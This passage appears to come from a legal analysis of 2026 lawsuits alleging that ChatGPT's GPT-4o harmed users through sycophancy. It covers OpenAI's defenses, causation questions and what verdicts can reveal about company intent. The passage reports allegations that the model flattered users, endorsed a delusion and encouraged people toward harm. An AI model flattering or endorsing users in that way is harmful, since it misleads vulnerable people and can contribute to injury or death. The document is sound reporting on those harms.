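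Private plaintiffs filed more suits in the same week. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three of them, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT is "designed to maximise engagement" and lacks adequate safeguards. The engagement allegation goes beyond what OpenAI has acknowledged. To prove it, the family would need to show which measure of engagement OpenAI was maximizing and where in the process it did so.

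### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI's filings in San Francisco describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Strict liability for defective design applies only to products, so if the court agrees, the plaintiffs will lose the claim that requires the least proof about OpenAI's conduct. The article predicts that such a ruling would be "dispositive". That seems too strong, because K.G.M. won on negligence after her judge ruled that platforms are not products.

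The ruling would still help OpenAI, because evidence of careful testing is a good defense against a negligence claim but not against strict liability. It would also make OpenAI's launch process, including the lack of a sycophancy test, more important to the case.

Courts have given little guidance on the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a different chatbot, a federal judge let design claims go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review says she determined that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of those claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question remained open and that the case settled before the court reached the merits. Either way, this was an early ruling by one trial judge, and California courts do not have to follow it.

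OpenAI also disputes causation. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, NBC News reported. Meta and YouTube similarly pointed to K.G.M.'s difficult childhood, but her jury only had to find that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not the only one.

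It may be harder to prove that sycophancy caused a harm than that ChatGPT did. Plaintiffs have to connect the harm to a flaw in the design, not just to the use of ChatGPT, for example by showing that a less agreeable model would have challenged a delusion that GPT-4o endorsed. This depends on each person's conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed two suits over the deaths of a mother and son to continue in separate courts. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's.

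In the Raine case, OpenAI also blamed the user's misuse of ChatGPT, including uses it said were unforeseeable. Product makers generally remain responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen, so the defense depends on what OpenAI should have expected. It is stronger when a user worked hard to get around the safeguards than when a user asked for personal advice and believed the answer. By May 2025, OpenAI had written that requests for personal advice were becoming much more common.

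OpenAI uses a related defense in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot company is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The defense is less suited to claims about sycophancy, which allege that the model encouraged a person rather than only informing him.

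Section 230 will probably help OpenAI less than it helps social media companies, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The First Amendment may be a better defense, because a chatbot's tendency to agree with people is harder to separate from what it writes than endless scrolling is from the posts on Instagram. But courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the San Francisco plaintiffs were still pursuing their cases on 1 December 2026. No court appears to have decided by then whether OpenAI was at fault in any of those cases.

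### What a verdict can settle about intent

A jury can find that OpenAI was negligent or that ChatGPT had a defective design without deciding what anyone at the company intended. A finding of malice would be closer to a finding about intent, but if the verdict form resembles the one in K.G.M., outsiders won't know whether the jurors thought OpenAI wanted to hurt people, ignored a danger it knew about, or concealed one. Lawyers could ask the judge to put these to the jury as separate questions, but the plaintiffs would have little reason to, since any one of the three is enough for punitive damages.

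Intending to flatter users is different from intending to injure them. A manager might have wanted ChatGPT to flatter people because he thought they would enjoy it, without expecting it to hurt anyone. Although he intended the sycophancy, a jury could correctly find that he acted without malice. A manager who disliked the flattery but left it in place, knowing it was dangerous, might have acted with malice without intending the sycophancy.

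A decision for OpenAI would also be hard to interpret. The jury might believe the company chose sycophancy on purpose and still decide that something else caused the plaintiff's injury. A judge might dismiss a claim on constitutional grounds before anyone examined the company's motives.

The cases may also reveal little about the April 2025 update. OpenAI withdrew it within days, whereas many plaintiffs describe conversations with GPT-4o that went on for months. A jury could find OpenAI at fault for the milder sycophancy it left in place without considering whether the April launch was an accident.

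The evidence in these cases may be more useful than the verdicts for learning what OpenAI intended. National Law Review expects the main dispute to be over access to internal records, including safety evaluations and discussions of product plans. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath about matters that OpenAI's postmortems leave out, such as who approved the April launch and why. A settlement could keep much of this private, as happened when TikTok and Snap settled K.G.M.'s claims on undisclosed terms days before the trial.
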